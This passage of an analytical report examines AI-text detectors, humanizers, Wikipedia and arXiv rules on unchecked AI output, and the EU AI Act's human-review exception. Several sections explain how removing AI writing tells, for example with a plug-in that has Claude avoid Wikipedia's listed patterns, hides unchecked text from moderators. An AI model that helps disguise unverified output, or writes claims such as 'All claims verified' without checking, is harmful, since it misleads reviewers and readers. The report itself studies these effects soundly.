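Newer commercial detectors seem fairer. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, examined applications to an American master's programme. GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8 percent of the people who had applied before ChatGPT could have helped them, and Pangram did so for 0.3 percent. They found no evidence of a higher rate among international applicants or people who had taken an English test. But non-native speakers who apply to a competitive programme probably write better English than many others.

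Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 free detectors on manuscripts that non-native academics had written between 2018 and 2022. The false positive rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Four detectors that used simple measures of word probability flagged at least 99.8 percent of the manuscripts.

### What human editing does to the score

The standard early test of edited AI text is *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), a collection of texts by ten small and medium-sized models. Experienced editors revised 2,187 of these texts. *Beemo* measures detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI text higher than a randomly chosen human text. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent.

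| Detector | AI text, unedited | Edited by experts | Edited by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 83.9% | 61.2% | 78.2% |
| Average word probability (best version) | 87.8% | 78.0% | 81.3% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 73.7% | 64.1% | 65.4% |
| RoBERTa, an older trained classifier | 67.0% | 49.1% | 50.0% |

In Beemo, human editing made AI text harder for all four detectors to recognise, usually more so than editing by another model. But the editors were told to check facts, remove invented claims and improve the style, so the results don't separate the effect of edits for accuracy from the effect of edits for style. The editors also changed about 70 percent of the text on average, although the instructions recommended 20 to 40 percent. Reviewer B changed about 4 percent of the library paragraph, so Beemo's results are weak evidence about how detectors would judge text in which someone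 corrected only two facts.

#### Measuring the amount of AI editing

A verdict of "human" or "AI" doesn't suit a text that both have worked on. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, trained a detector to estimate how much AI has changed a text. They took human texts and had language models edit them, using 303 instructions that ranged from fixing mistakes to adding detail. For each original x and edited version y, they calculated

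change = 1 − similarity(x, y)

Thai and colleagues measured similarity with the same cosine measure that Baumler and colleagues used for style, but applied it to the texts' meaning. They then trained the detector to estimate the change using only the edited version, since readers normally don't have the original. The detector classified texts as human-written, AI-edited or AI-written with 90 percent accuracy.

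When the researchers tried the detector on Beemo, the experts' editing lowered the score in 88.9 percent of documents, by an average of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, though the size of the drop varied a lot. In a separate test, another round of AI editing lowered the scores of AI-written texts by only 0.05 on average. So the detector seems to respond to human wording and not just to any editing, even though it learned from AI edits of human texts, not human edits of AI texts. Three of the four researchers work at Pangram.

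*MixDetect* (2026) estimates AI editing word by word and finds a similar pattern. Its overall score falls when people edit AI text and hardly changes when people edit human text.

Older detectors are less consistent. Park and colleagues compared the academics' manuscripts before and after professional editors improved the English. Editing cut the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7 to 7.6 percent but raised that of another, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2 to 31.6 percent. People wrote and edited all the manuscripts, so the verdicts changed because of style alone.

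#### Plainer words and the chains of editors

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that AI-written documents had a more varied vocabulary than human ones, by about two standard deviations. In Jabarian and Imas's passages, the AI text also had a more varied vocabulary, for all four models in all six genres. These results complicate the earlier suggestion that Mezeklieva's participants had made their articles more like model output by using a narrower vocabulary. A narrower vocabulary within a single document may be closer to human writing, even if AI texts reuse the same words across a large collection.

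Shan and colleagues also found that AI editing of human text leaves a different trace from AI writing. Vocabulary became only slightly more varied, and the main change was in the proportion of words that carry content. A detector trained only on fully AI-written documents may therefore miss a document that a person wrote and a chatbot polished.

### The limit on any detector

If AI text became identical to human text, no detector could do better than guessing. Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), whose result Mao and colleagues describe, showed that the difference between the two limits every detector:

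AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

TV stands for *total variation distance*. It is the largest difference, across all sets of texts, between the chance that an AI text belongs to the set and the chance that a human text does. It is 0 if models and people produce every text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

The formula follows because the texts a detector flags are also a set. If the detector flags a share x of human texts, it can flag at most a share x + TV of AI texts, or all of them if x + TV exceeds 1. AUROC is the average share of AI texts flagged as x goes from 0 to 1, so averaging the smaller of 1 and x + TV gives the right-hand side of the formula.

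When TV is 0.1, the limit is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing. When TV is 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent could catch at most 11 percent of AI texts when TV is 0.1 and 51 percent when it is 0.5.

Detection can still work today despite the limit. Pangram's lowest AUROC in Jabarian and Imas's main test was 0.9979, which is possible only if TV is at least about 0.93 for those texts. Human editing probably reduces TV, but we can't tell by how much from a detector's poor result. Binoculars may have done badly on Beemo's edited texts because the differences between human and AI text had disappeared or because it failed to detect them.

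#### Why more text helps

Longer texts give a detector more evidence, so a weak sign of AI writing can become useful when it appears repeatedly. Suppose that a sentence pattern occurs in 60 percent of AI sentences and 50 percent of human ones, and that sentences are independent of one another.

| Sentences | TV | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.595 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 0.95 |

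A writer who likes a pattern will use it often, so real sentences aren't independent and the true gain is smaller. Combining evidence from several texts by the same person can help a detector in the same way.

Flagging someone because any one of their texts looks suspicious increases false positives. If a detector wrongly flags 0.2 percent of essays, and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 1 percent of honest applicants who submit five. Running several detectors on one text carries the same risk. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors, each with a false positive rate of 1 percent, and flagged an abstract if any of them did. Together, the detectors flagged 11.9 percent of human-written abstracts.

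### How detectors and AI text keep changing

Some humanizers get AI text past some detectors, at least for a time. When Jabarian and Imas ran their AI passages through a commercial humanizer, GPTZero missed between 26 and 77 percent of them, depending on the model and genre. OriginalityAI missed at most 21 percent and Pangram at most 5 percent. Detector companies can train on the humanizer's output, and the humanizer's makers can change their product in response. Jabarian and Imas expect this contest to continue and recommend regular public audits, like the stress tests regulators use for banks.

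Humanizers can also add false statements. One passage in the study was an AI-written news story about a bill in the North Dakota Senate. The humanized version introduced a state employee called Whitney Mangus and attributed the outcome to "a recent court loss". Neither was in the draft. Jabarian and Imas didn't count such changes, so it is unclear how common they are. But a reviewer who humanizes a draft after checking it may publish new errors. Someone therefore has to check the text again, which adds to the seconds that the humanizer takes.

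Detectors can also fail because a new model writes differently, even when nobody is trying to evade them. Nakajima and Mizuno trained detectors on each company's past models and tested them on its next one. For 18 of 20 new models, the detectors caught at least 85 percent of the rewritten abstracts. They caught only 26.6 percent for GPT-5 and 3.8 percent for Meta's Muse-Glimmer, the two models whose vocabulary differed most from their predecessors'. A detector trained on Muse-Glimmer's output caught 97.4 percent.

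Updating a detector doesn't solve the problem permanently. Detectors trained on OpenAI's latest models missed almost all of GPT-4's rewrites. A single detector trained on all 23 models kept false positives near 1 percent but still missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. An accuracy claim means little without the detector's version and the names of the models whose text it was tested on.

Newer detectors also assess more than wording. *IdeaLens* (2026) introduces a detector that estimates whether a person or a model came up with a text's ideas. In one test, language models repeatedly edited 4,145 human drafts until the models had written almost every word. IdeaLens flagged no more than 0.6 percent of the drafts at any stage, while Pangram 4 flagged a growing share that reached 48.5 percent.

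Desai and colleagues also included the reverse case, which is closer to disguise, where people wrote stories in their own words from a model's ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the ideas as AI in 98 percent of these stories, and IdeaLens did so in 68 percent. Removing words like "pivotal" may therefore do less to hide a text's origin in future. But a short council notice gives a detector far fewer choices of plot and structure to examine than a story does.

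### Accuracy is not part of the score

None of these methods compares the library paragraph with the door counter or looks for Harlan and Price. A false figure can be as predictable as a true one, and a watermark survives in a sentence whether or not it is correct. Desai and colleagues gave their chatbots no web access or other tools, so the chatbots also had only the text to judge. A chatbot with a search tool could check the facts, but that would be a different test from asking who wrote the text.

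A detector would probably rate reviewer A's version of the library paragraph as more human than B's, because A changed far more of the model's wording, even though A left both errors in and B corrected them. The paragraph is only 120 words, though, so the result could go either way. If the council accepted a low AI score as proof of human review, it might publish A's paragraph and send B's back for more work.

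## What later readers lose when the signs of AI writing are removed

Wikipedia volunteers and moderators at arXiv, a repository where scientists post papers before peer review, receive far more text than they can check against its sources. Both groups look for signs that someone pasted in a chatbot's output without reading it, and they examine text with those signs more closely. If an author removes the signs but leaves the errors, the text gets no extra scrutiny.

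### How Wikipedia's volunteers use the signs

WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group, maintains Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which illustrates each sign with real edits. The signs include words such as "pivotal" and "underscores", formatting codes that work in a chatbot but not on Wikipedia, and remarks like "I hope this helps". By October 2026, disclaimers about the limits of sources were also among the most common signs in new AI text.

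Volunteers use the signs of AI writing to find text to check. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* tells them to remove any reference that doesn't exist, along with the content it supposedly supports, and then to make sure that the article accurately summarises its remaining sources.

Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing warns against treating the signs as the problem, because fixing only the signs "could just make detection harder". A 2025 version also explained that AI text with no surface defects might still have deeper problems. The current version keeps the warning but not that explanation.

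Removing the signs also shifts work to other people. Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal agreement that contributors will put in enough effort that others don't have to "clean up after them". Someone who polishes an AI draft without opening its sources leaves others to correct it and makes it harder for them to see that it needs correcting.

Contributors can also create a misleading record of review. Wikipedia lets them attach a short summary to each edit, and AI-written summaries often assure readers that the edit is neutral and well sourced. One from July 2026 includes the sentence "All claims verified." A chatbot can write that sentence whether or not anyone verified anything. In a note on an October 2026 draft, the contributor disclosed that a professional English teacher had reviewed and corrected the text. The contributor also mentioned tone, structure and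 compliance with Wikipedia's guidelines, but not looking up any sources.

#### The guide as a humanizer

In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen used the Wikipedia volunteers' list of signs of AI writing to build a humanizer. Edwards (2026), in *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*, describes it as a plug-in that instructs the AI model Claude to avoid 24 patterns of language and formatting from the list. Chen wrote that, with such a detailed list, "you can just tell your LLM to … not do that". Roth (2026), in *This plugin uses Wikipedia’s AI-spotting guide*, also reports that the patterns came from the list.

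A model can avoid all 24 patterns without checking any sources, so publishing the list helps people hide unchecked text as well as find it. The volunteers add new signs in response, but those are public too. For example, one new sign is a warning that the available information doesn't establish some firm conclusion. Such warnings were almost unknown in AI text before mid-2026.

### How Wikipedia's deletion rule changed

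In August 2025 Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule, G15, that lets an administrator quickly delete some AI-generated pages. As Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* explains, deletion normally takes a week of discussion. The rule was then titled "LLM-generated pages without human review".

Wikipedia's editors chose three signs of AI writing for their rapid deletion policy: leftover chatbot text, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"; citations to papers that don't exist; and citations to real sources on an unrelated subject, such as beetle research in an article on computer science. According to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, the editors took leftover chatbot text to mean that the person hadn't even proofread the page. *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content* reports that words like "moreover"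 were too weak to count on their own.

By October 2026 G15's title was "Unambiguously LLM-generated pages". The change probably came after March 2026, when editors banned AI-generated content from new and existing articles. Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content refers to such a broad ban but still lists G15 under its old title. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that the guideline before the ban prohibited only using AI to write new articles from scratch. Contributors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, as long as a person reviews the suggestions and the model adds no content.

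The old title made missing review the reason for deletion, so a contributor could at least argue that they had checked an AI-written page. The new title makes AI origin the reason, which fits the March ban on AI articles, even carefully checked ones. But it also gives careful contributors a reason to hide where their text came from. It's unclear how much this matters in practice, since the rule still relies on only the most objective signs, and a high detector score isn't grounds for deletion.

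Because of the word "unambiguously", a contributor who deletes "Here is your Wikipedia article on" can turn a clear case into a doubtful one. If the page contains no other objective sign, volunteers who want to remove the page have to use a slower process.

Signs of AI writing in a few edits can change how editors treat a contributor's other edits. Under the guideline on presumptive removal, once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they may undo that person's edits without reviewing each one, provided the edits match the timing and pattern of others that are very likely AI-generated. Anyone may restore the text, but they must first review it and its sources closely and take responsibility for it. A contributor who hides the signs early on may therefore protect a long series of unchecked edits from this kind of removal.

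### arXiv's penalty for unchecked output

On 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a penalty for authors who don't check a model's output. Dietterich (2026) first reminded authors that each of them is fully responsible for a paper's contents, however they produced it. According to the full statement, which FlowingData reproduces, the penalty applies when a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that its authors did not check the output. arXiv bans them for a year, after which a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept their papers before they can post them on arXiv.

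Dietterich gave two kinds of evidence, invented references and leftover remarks from the model. One of his sample remarks is an offer to change a 200-word summary. Another is a note to the author that the data in a table are illustrative and need replacing with real numbers. He argued that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

The rule still lets researchers use a model to draft, edit or analyse, according to The Next Web. A section chair must confirm the moderators' evidence before arXiv imposes a ban, and authors can appeal.

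Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, gave more details to CERN Courier (2026). An algorithm looks for suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. After the year ends, authors can ask for reinstatement. Sigurðsson said that arXiv requires peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases", depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically lifts the requirement after three such submissions. These terms sound milder than Dietterich's announcement. Co-authors normally share responsibility, but arXiv would not suspend a collaboration of thousands because one member had posted a bad paper.

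Some researchers doubt that arXiv can enforce the ban. It received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity, points out that Zhao and colleagues' estimates imply thousands of arXiv papers with invented references each year. Staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. Richardson argues that authors will have little reason to change if staff pursue only a few cases. Anna Abalkina, who also studies research integrity, welcomes the ban because science has many rules and few ways of enforcing them.

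Authors can also adapt. Sigurðsson said that detection tools have a short useful life because AI changes and "users react to arXiv measures". An author who hears about the ban might reread the whole paper or just search it for phrases like "would you like me to". Only rereading is likely to reveal a mistake in the results, but either approach would remove the remark that might have alerted a moderator.

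### What a quick edit removes and what it leaves

Wikipedia and arXiv both treat leftover chatbot remarks and invented references as evidence that nobody checked a text. An author can delete the remarks in seconds without knowing anything about the subject, but rewording the text around an invented reference leaves the reference in place. Reviewer A, for example, changed a quarter of the library paragraph without removing the invented reference to Harlan and Price.

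| What a reader might notice | Does polishing the text remove it? | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| "I hope this helps" | Yes | Any errors in the text |
| A note that a table's data are illustrative | Yes | The made-up data |
| A ChatGPT tag in a web link | Yes | A source that may not support the claim |
| An invented reference | No | The reference and an unsupported claim |
| A real source that doesn't support the claim | No | The source and an unsupported claim |

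With the note about illustrative data in place, any reader can see that the numbers aren't real. If an author deletes only the note, the placeholder numbers look like results.

Some invented references are easy to expose. Each 13-digit ISBN, the number that identifies a book, has a last digit that someone can calculate from the others. If the digits are d₁ to d₁₃, then

d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃ + 3d₄ + … + 3d₁₂ + d₁₃

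must be a multiple of 10. A random 13-digit number passes only one time in ten, so a failure strongly suggests a mistake or an invention. Scientific papers have a similar identifier, the DOI, which should lead to the paper itself. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing includes an example in which ChatGPT cited two papers that don't exist and gave them DOIs belonging to other papers. The supposed author of one, from 1967, had been dead for more than 30 years.

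It takes longer to notice that a real source doesn't support a claim. In another example, a passage about Edmund Burke cites page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative*. The book exists, but a search of its text finds no mention of Burke. Someone who checked only whether the book existed would have approved the citation.

Tay, a university librarian, tested 100 references from academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent references, because they retrieve real papers. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. As more authors use these tools, this kind of error may become a larger share of the problem, and moderators will probably find fewer invented references to use as incontrovertible evidence, even if many claims remain unsupported.

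Authors can also treat invented references as a cosmetic problem. They could search for every title and delete the references with no match, but keep the sentences that relied on them. The paper would then make the same unsupported claims, with fewer signs to warn the reader. This is why WikiProject AI Cleanup tells volunteers to remove the claim along with the reference.

Asking the author is another way to find out whether they checked. If a link looks invented, the guide suggests asking how it got there. An author who can supply the right link or the relevant passage from the real source probably made an ordinary mistake. Rewording the draft doesn't help an author explain how the link got there.

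### How many unchecked texts a moderator would miss

Suppose moderators receive 1,000 submissions, including 200 that their authors haven't checked. Signs of AI writing appear in 70 percent of the unchecked submissions and 5 percent of the others. These numbers are made up because nobody seems to have measured the real ones. If moderators flag every submission with these signs, they flag 140 unchecked submissions and 40 others.

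Now suppose that half of the 200 authors remove the signs and change nothing else.

| | Nobody removes the signs | Half of the unchecked authors do |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked texts flagged | 140 | 70 |
| Other texts flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 78% | 64% |
| Unchecked texts missed | 60 | 130 |
| Unchecked share of unflagged texts | 7% | 15% |

The moderators now miss more than twice as many unchecked texts. Ordinary readers are also worse off, because a submission without signs of AI writing is about twice as likely to be unchecked as before.

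Moderators could make up for this by checking more submissions, but they would have to check more than three times as many. Before the disguise, they find 140 unchecked texts by examining 180 submissions. After it, they find 70 by examining all 110 flagged submissions. To find another 70, they would have to examine about 479 of the unflagged ones, for a total of about 589.

The signs remain useful for a long time, though. If a share r of the unchecked authors remove them, flagging does no better than picking submissions at random once

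0.7 · (1 − r) = 0.05

which happens when r is about 93 percent. Until then, a flagged submission is still more likely than average to be unchecked.

Careful authors may also remove the signs, perhaps because they worry about being judged for using AI. If half of them do, moderators mistakenly flag only 20 checked texts, and 78 percent of their flags are right, the same as when nobody hid anything. But they still miss 130 unchecked texts. Moderators who tracked only the share of correct flags wouldn't notice that their method had become worse.

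The example also assumes that authors correct no errors while removing the signs. If rewording leads some of them to check the text, fewer than 130 unchecked texts would get through.

### When the signs point to the wrong people

Many people are bad at recognising AI writing, which is a good reason to object to using its signs at all. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing cites a 2025 study of German theses in which people recognised 57 percent of AI texts and 64 percent of human ones. In another study, expert readers identified 90 percent of AI texts and wrongly flagged only 3.3 percent of human ones, while people who rarely used language models did little better than chance.

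If the 200 unchecked submissions in the screening example were all AI-written and the other 800 were all human-written, readers as accurate as those in the thesis study would flag 402 submissions, and only 28 percent of the flags would be right. The experts would flag about 206, and 87 percent would be right.

The guide also lists features that people mistake for evidence of AI, including perfect grammar, formal prose and a mix of casual and technical language. That mix may just mean the writer is young, works in a technical field or is neurodivergent. False accusations can drive new editors away from Wikipedia.

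How unfair this is depends on what moderators do after a flag. The 40 authors flagged by mistake in the original example lose very little if moderators look up a few references, but they are penalized for their writing style if moderators delete their submissions or ban them. Wikipedia's speedy-deletion rule and arXiv's ban both require stronger evidence than style. Presumptive removal is harsher because editors may undo a contribution without checking that particular text, though they must first establish the contributor's history of AI use.

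Even harmless checks can be unfair if some groups get more of them. Suppose that non-native speakers who check their work show the signs of AI writing twice as often as other careful authors, and both groups make the same number of mistakes. Moderators who look for those signs would examine the non-native speakers' work twice as often and find about twice as many of their mistakes. Anyone who looked only at the mistakes found would think that non-native speakers were less careful.

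Software can reduce the need for signs by checking every submission for references that don't exist, however the prose sounds. Deciding whether a real source supports a claim usually takes a person longer, so moderators still have to choose which submissions to read closely. Choosing 180 of the 1,000 at random would treat all authors alike, but it would find only about 36 of the 200 unchecked texts, whether or not the signs had been removed.

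## What European law accepts as human review

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has had "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (20 July 2026) explain which texts the rule covers. A text is published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, so private letters and pages on a company's internal network don't count. Matters of public interest can be local, and include politics, public services, health and science. A newspaper that posts an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision must label or review it,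 but someone who publishes an AI-generated fantasy novel need not. Text from systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, such as a police warning about a terrorist threat, is exempt even without review. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Eastmere, the made-up town with the library, budgets in pounds, so it is presumably in the UK. The Act doesn't apply directly there, as the law firm Bristows points out in *The European Commission's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. If Eastmere were in Ireland and the council put the library paragraph on its website, the council would have to label it or rely on the exception for reviewed text, because the paragraph would inform the public about a local service.

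### The incentive to claim a review

Because disclosing AI use often lowers trust, many publishers will want to avoid the label. The exception gives them a reason to check their text, but also to claim a check that never happened, because readers see the same unlabelled page either way.

The threat of a fine counters this. Breaking the rule can cost up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, and for EU institutions it is €750,000.

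A small company with a turnover of €2 million that publishes 500 AI-written notices a year and refuses to label them would spend €10,000 a year checking them, if each check takes half an hour and staff time costs €40 an hour. The largest possible fine is €60,000, so on cost alone, checking is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of the maximum fine is above one in six. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion and the same 500 notices, the maximum is €30 million and the threshold falls to one in 3,000. Most real fines would presumably be below the maximum, so both thresholds should be higher. But authorities consider whether a breach was intentional, so a publisher that knowingly makes a false claim to have reviewed its notices could be fined more than a careless one.

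The exception fits awkwardly with the purpose of the label. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the label is meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. A review can change how trustworthy the text is but not its origin, since a model still wrote the draft. The Act therefore comes close to treating origin as irrelevant once someone has checked the content and taken responsibility for it. Nothing in Article 50(4) prohibits a publisher that has properly reviewed a text from also removing every sign of AI writing.

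### The Commission's tests for review

Publishers can use either human review or editorial control, which the guidelines define separately. Human review requires someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the content's substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. Editorial control requires someone such as an editor-in-chief to actually use their authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including whether its facts are right and its sources trustworthy. An employee who is only allowed to adjust the wording presumably can't exercise editorial control, but could carry out a human review if they know the subject.

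Several weaker kinds of checking don't count:

- checking only the spelling or grammar
- having another AI system do the review
- having an editorial policy without applying it to the text
- approving the text quickly without engaging with its content

This is a stricter standard than being in the loop in Baum and Laux's sense, which a routine sign-off can meet.

The Commission's shorter explanations are less clear. Its question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, mentions fact-checking under editorial control but leaves it out of the definition of human review, so a publisher who read only that page could miss the most important requirement. Even the guidelines include an example that someone could use to defend approving text without checking it carefully. In that example, AI-generated safety warnings qualify if a public official has approved them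 and the relevant agency takes responsibility. It doesn't mention fact-checking, though the official would presumably still have to meet the general test.

A person or organisation must also hold editorial responsibility, which means ultimate legal responsibility for publishing the text, and readers must be able to find out who it is and how to contact them. Both review and responsibility are required, so a council that accepts responsibility for an unchecked paragraph still has to label it.

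A publisher also loses the exception if someone uses AI to make any substantive change after an editor has properly reviewed and signed off the text. The guidelines treat text as AI-generated again if AI is used to "modify, supplement, or reformulate" it after sign-off.

### Reviewers A and B under these rules

The Commission's guidelines don't cover editing that hides a text's origin, so the answers below are inferences from the guidelines' general tests. They assume that the council takes editorial responsibility and that its reviewers know enough about the library.

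| What happens to the library paragraph | Does it need a label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A rewords it and checks nothing | Probably yes | Nobody has checked the facts |
| Reviewer B corrects the figure and replaces the source | Probably no | B has examined the substance |
| Someone checks every claim in a sound draft and changes nothing | Probably no | A review doesn't have to lead to edits |
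| B approves it, then an officer runs it through a humanizer | Probably yes | AI has reworded it since the review |
| An officer runs it through a humanizer, then B checks the result | Probably no | B has reviewed the final wording |

Reviewer A did more than correct grammar, and could argue that deleting the sentence about "multifaceted" services involved a judgement about substance. That defence seems weak because the paragraph still has a false figure and an invented source.

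A strict authority could also decide that Reviewer B checked too few claims. B checked the rise in visits and the source, but not the £18,000 staffing cost or whether the budget lasts until April. The guidelines require reviewers to at least check the content's accuracy, but don't specify how many claims they must check.

An officer's use of a humanizer after B's approval is harder to judge. "Reformulate" describes what a humanizer does, though the officer might argue that new wording with the same facts isn't a substantive change. Since humanizers can add false statements, the officer can't know that the facts are the same without rereading the text. If the officer uses the humanizer first and B then reviews its output, this problem disappears, although the text's AI origin is just as well hidden.

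The code of practice may also restrict some humanizers. Bristows reports that AI companies that sign it agree not to market tools whose purpose is to get around machine-readable marks, such as watermarks. This commitment wouldn't bind a humanizer company that hasn't signed, and a signatory could say its tool is for improving tone.

### What publishers must record

The voluntary code gives publishers a recognised way to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published the final version in June 2026. The Commission found it adequate on 8 July, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board endorsed that assessment the next day, according to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The European Commission reports that about 190 organisations, including AI companies as well as publishers, had signed by the end of July.

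The European Commission's *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2025) had the most demanding record-keeping requirements. The *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) removed two items, and the final code also drops the duty to show that individual texts were reviewed.

| Record | December 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
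|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds editorial responsibility | Required | Required | Required |
| How the publisher organises and staffs reviews | Required | Required | Required |
| Evidence that published texts had a review | Required | Required | Not required |
| Date of review and approval | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Reference to the approved version | Required | Not required | Not required |
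| What the review involved | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Media companies that already follow editorial standards and media regulation can rely on their existing procedures. Other signatories need a review or editorial control policy proportionate to their size, and must publish contact details for whoever is responsible. The final code makes explicit that they don't have to document each review.

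Bontcheva and colleagues explain that they made parts of the first draft voluntary because those parts went beyond what the Act requires. They don't list the parts, which may have included the date and the reference to the approved version. There is a reasonable case for the lighter version, since a small charity might otherwise have to keep a file on every notice it posts, and journalists have sources to protect.

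The lost records would have included a reference to the approved version, which an authority could have compared with the published page to spot a humanizer's later changes. They wouldn't have helped much with Reviewer A, because the first draft of the code didn't call for publishers to keep the original AI text or note which sources the reviewer had opened. Reviewers A and B could both have filed the same kind of record, with a date, a name and a link to the final paragraph.

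### Could an authority tell disguise from verification?

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers EU institutions, and the Commission's AI Office has a smaller role that mainly concerns companies that use AI systems built on their own models. Authorities can start an investigation themselves or respond to a complaint from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach.

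If an authority investigated the library paragraph, it couldn't tell from the records the final code requires which reviewer had handled it, because the council would produce the same policy and name the same responsible person in either case. The authority could ask for earlier drafts or a list of sources, but the code doesn't require the council to keep them.

They could also check the paragraph itself. If they searched for Harlan and Price and found nothing, they would know that the council's fact-check had failed or never taken place. But careful reviewers miss errors too, so a remaining error can't prove that nobody checked. Suppose that 20 percent of unlabelled AI texts had no real review, that 60 percent of those contain a false claim, and that 30 percent of the reviewed ones do. The chance that a text with a false claim had no review is then

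(0.2 · 0.6) / (0.2 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.3) = 0.33

With these made-up numbers, finding an error could raise the suspicion from 20 to only 33 percent. An invented source should raise it further than a subtle mistake would, because a reviewer who searches for the source will usually discover that it doesn't exist. If the model's draft happened to be correct, investigators would find no errors in A's version and would be unlikely to discover that A had checked nothing.

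Hiding a text's AI origin probably matters more before an investigation starts. A resident who recognises a chatbot's style in an unlabelled council notice might complain, but A's edits would give them less reason to. If nobody complained, the authority would never ask for the council's records, however good they were.

Under the guidelines, authorities should concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, while publishers who haven't signed can expect more requests for information. This focus makes sense for labels, which anyone can see on the page. It works less well for reviews, because a publisher can have the required policy while its staff approve texts without reading them. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) emphasises that signing doesn't guarantee compliance. An authority can still decide that a signatory has broken the Act.

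Garina expected much to depend on how authorities apply the rules, and there are few examples so far. A month after the new duties began, *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* (Kovalchuk, 2026) still discussed what they might achieve. By early December 2026, no authority seems to have announced a penalty for a false claim of human review, although some may have investigations that aren't public. It is therefore unclear how much evidence of fact-checking an authority would demand.

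### Article 14 and high-risk systems

Article 14 of the AI Act sets a separate rule on human oversight for systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those used in recruitment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. For example, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system.

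A publisher can avoid the review in Article 50(4) by adding a label, but a label doesn't remove the duties in Article 14. The two articles also apply in different cases. If an AI system ranks job applicants and writes a summary of each for a recruiter, Article 14 applies to the system, but Article 50(4) doesn't apply to the summaries because nobody publishes them. Article 50(4) does apply to the library paragraph, while Article 14 doesn't apply to the system that wrote it.

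Article 14 mostly concerns whether people can intervene, not whether they check each output. A recruiter could have every control that Article 14 requires and still accept an inaccurate summary without reading the application. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

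Article 14 also doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists human oversight and automatic logging among the postponed duties. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

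## Deployed systems that relied on human review

CNET, Deloitte Australia and the police technology company Axon have each said that a person reviews their AI output. Journalists, officials and campaigners have since published enough documents to compare those promises with what reviewers could see, what they missed and what record they left. CNET's is the only case in which someone said that the text should look human-written, and they said so after the site had published its faulty articles.

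### CNET's finance articles

Between late 2022 and early 2023, the technology news site CNET published 77 short finance explainers that an in-house AI system had helped write. According to B&T, Connie Guglielmo, then CNET's editor-in-chief, wrote that an editor with expertise in the subject would review, fact-check and edit every article before publication.

One article implied that $10,000 in a savings account paying 3 percent would earn $10,300 in a year. The interest is 10,000 × 0.03, or $300, and $10,300 is the balance at the end of the year. An editor could have caught this without looking anything up.

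After someone reported an error, CNET's editors reviewed all 77 articles again. The Decoder's *CNET sets new guardrails for AI-generated content* reports that they found incorrect information in 41 of them (53 percent). A few needed major corrections, while others had smaller faults, such as transposed numbers and incomplete company names. Nobody has said how many errors the editors removed before publication, so these figures don't show what share they caught. But the second review found many errors that the first had missed, presumably because the editors were now looking for them.

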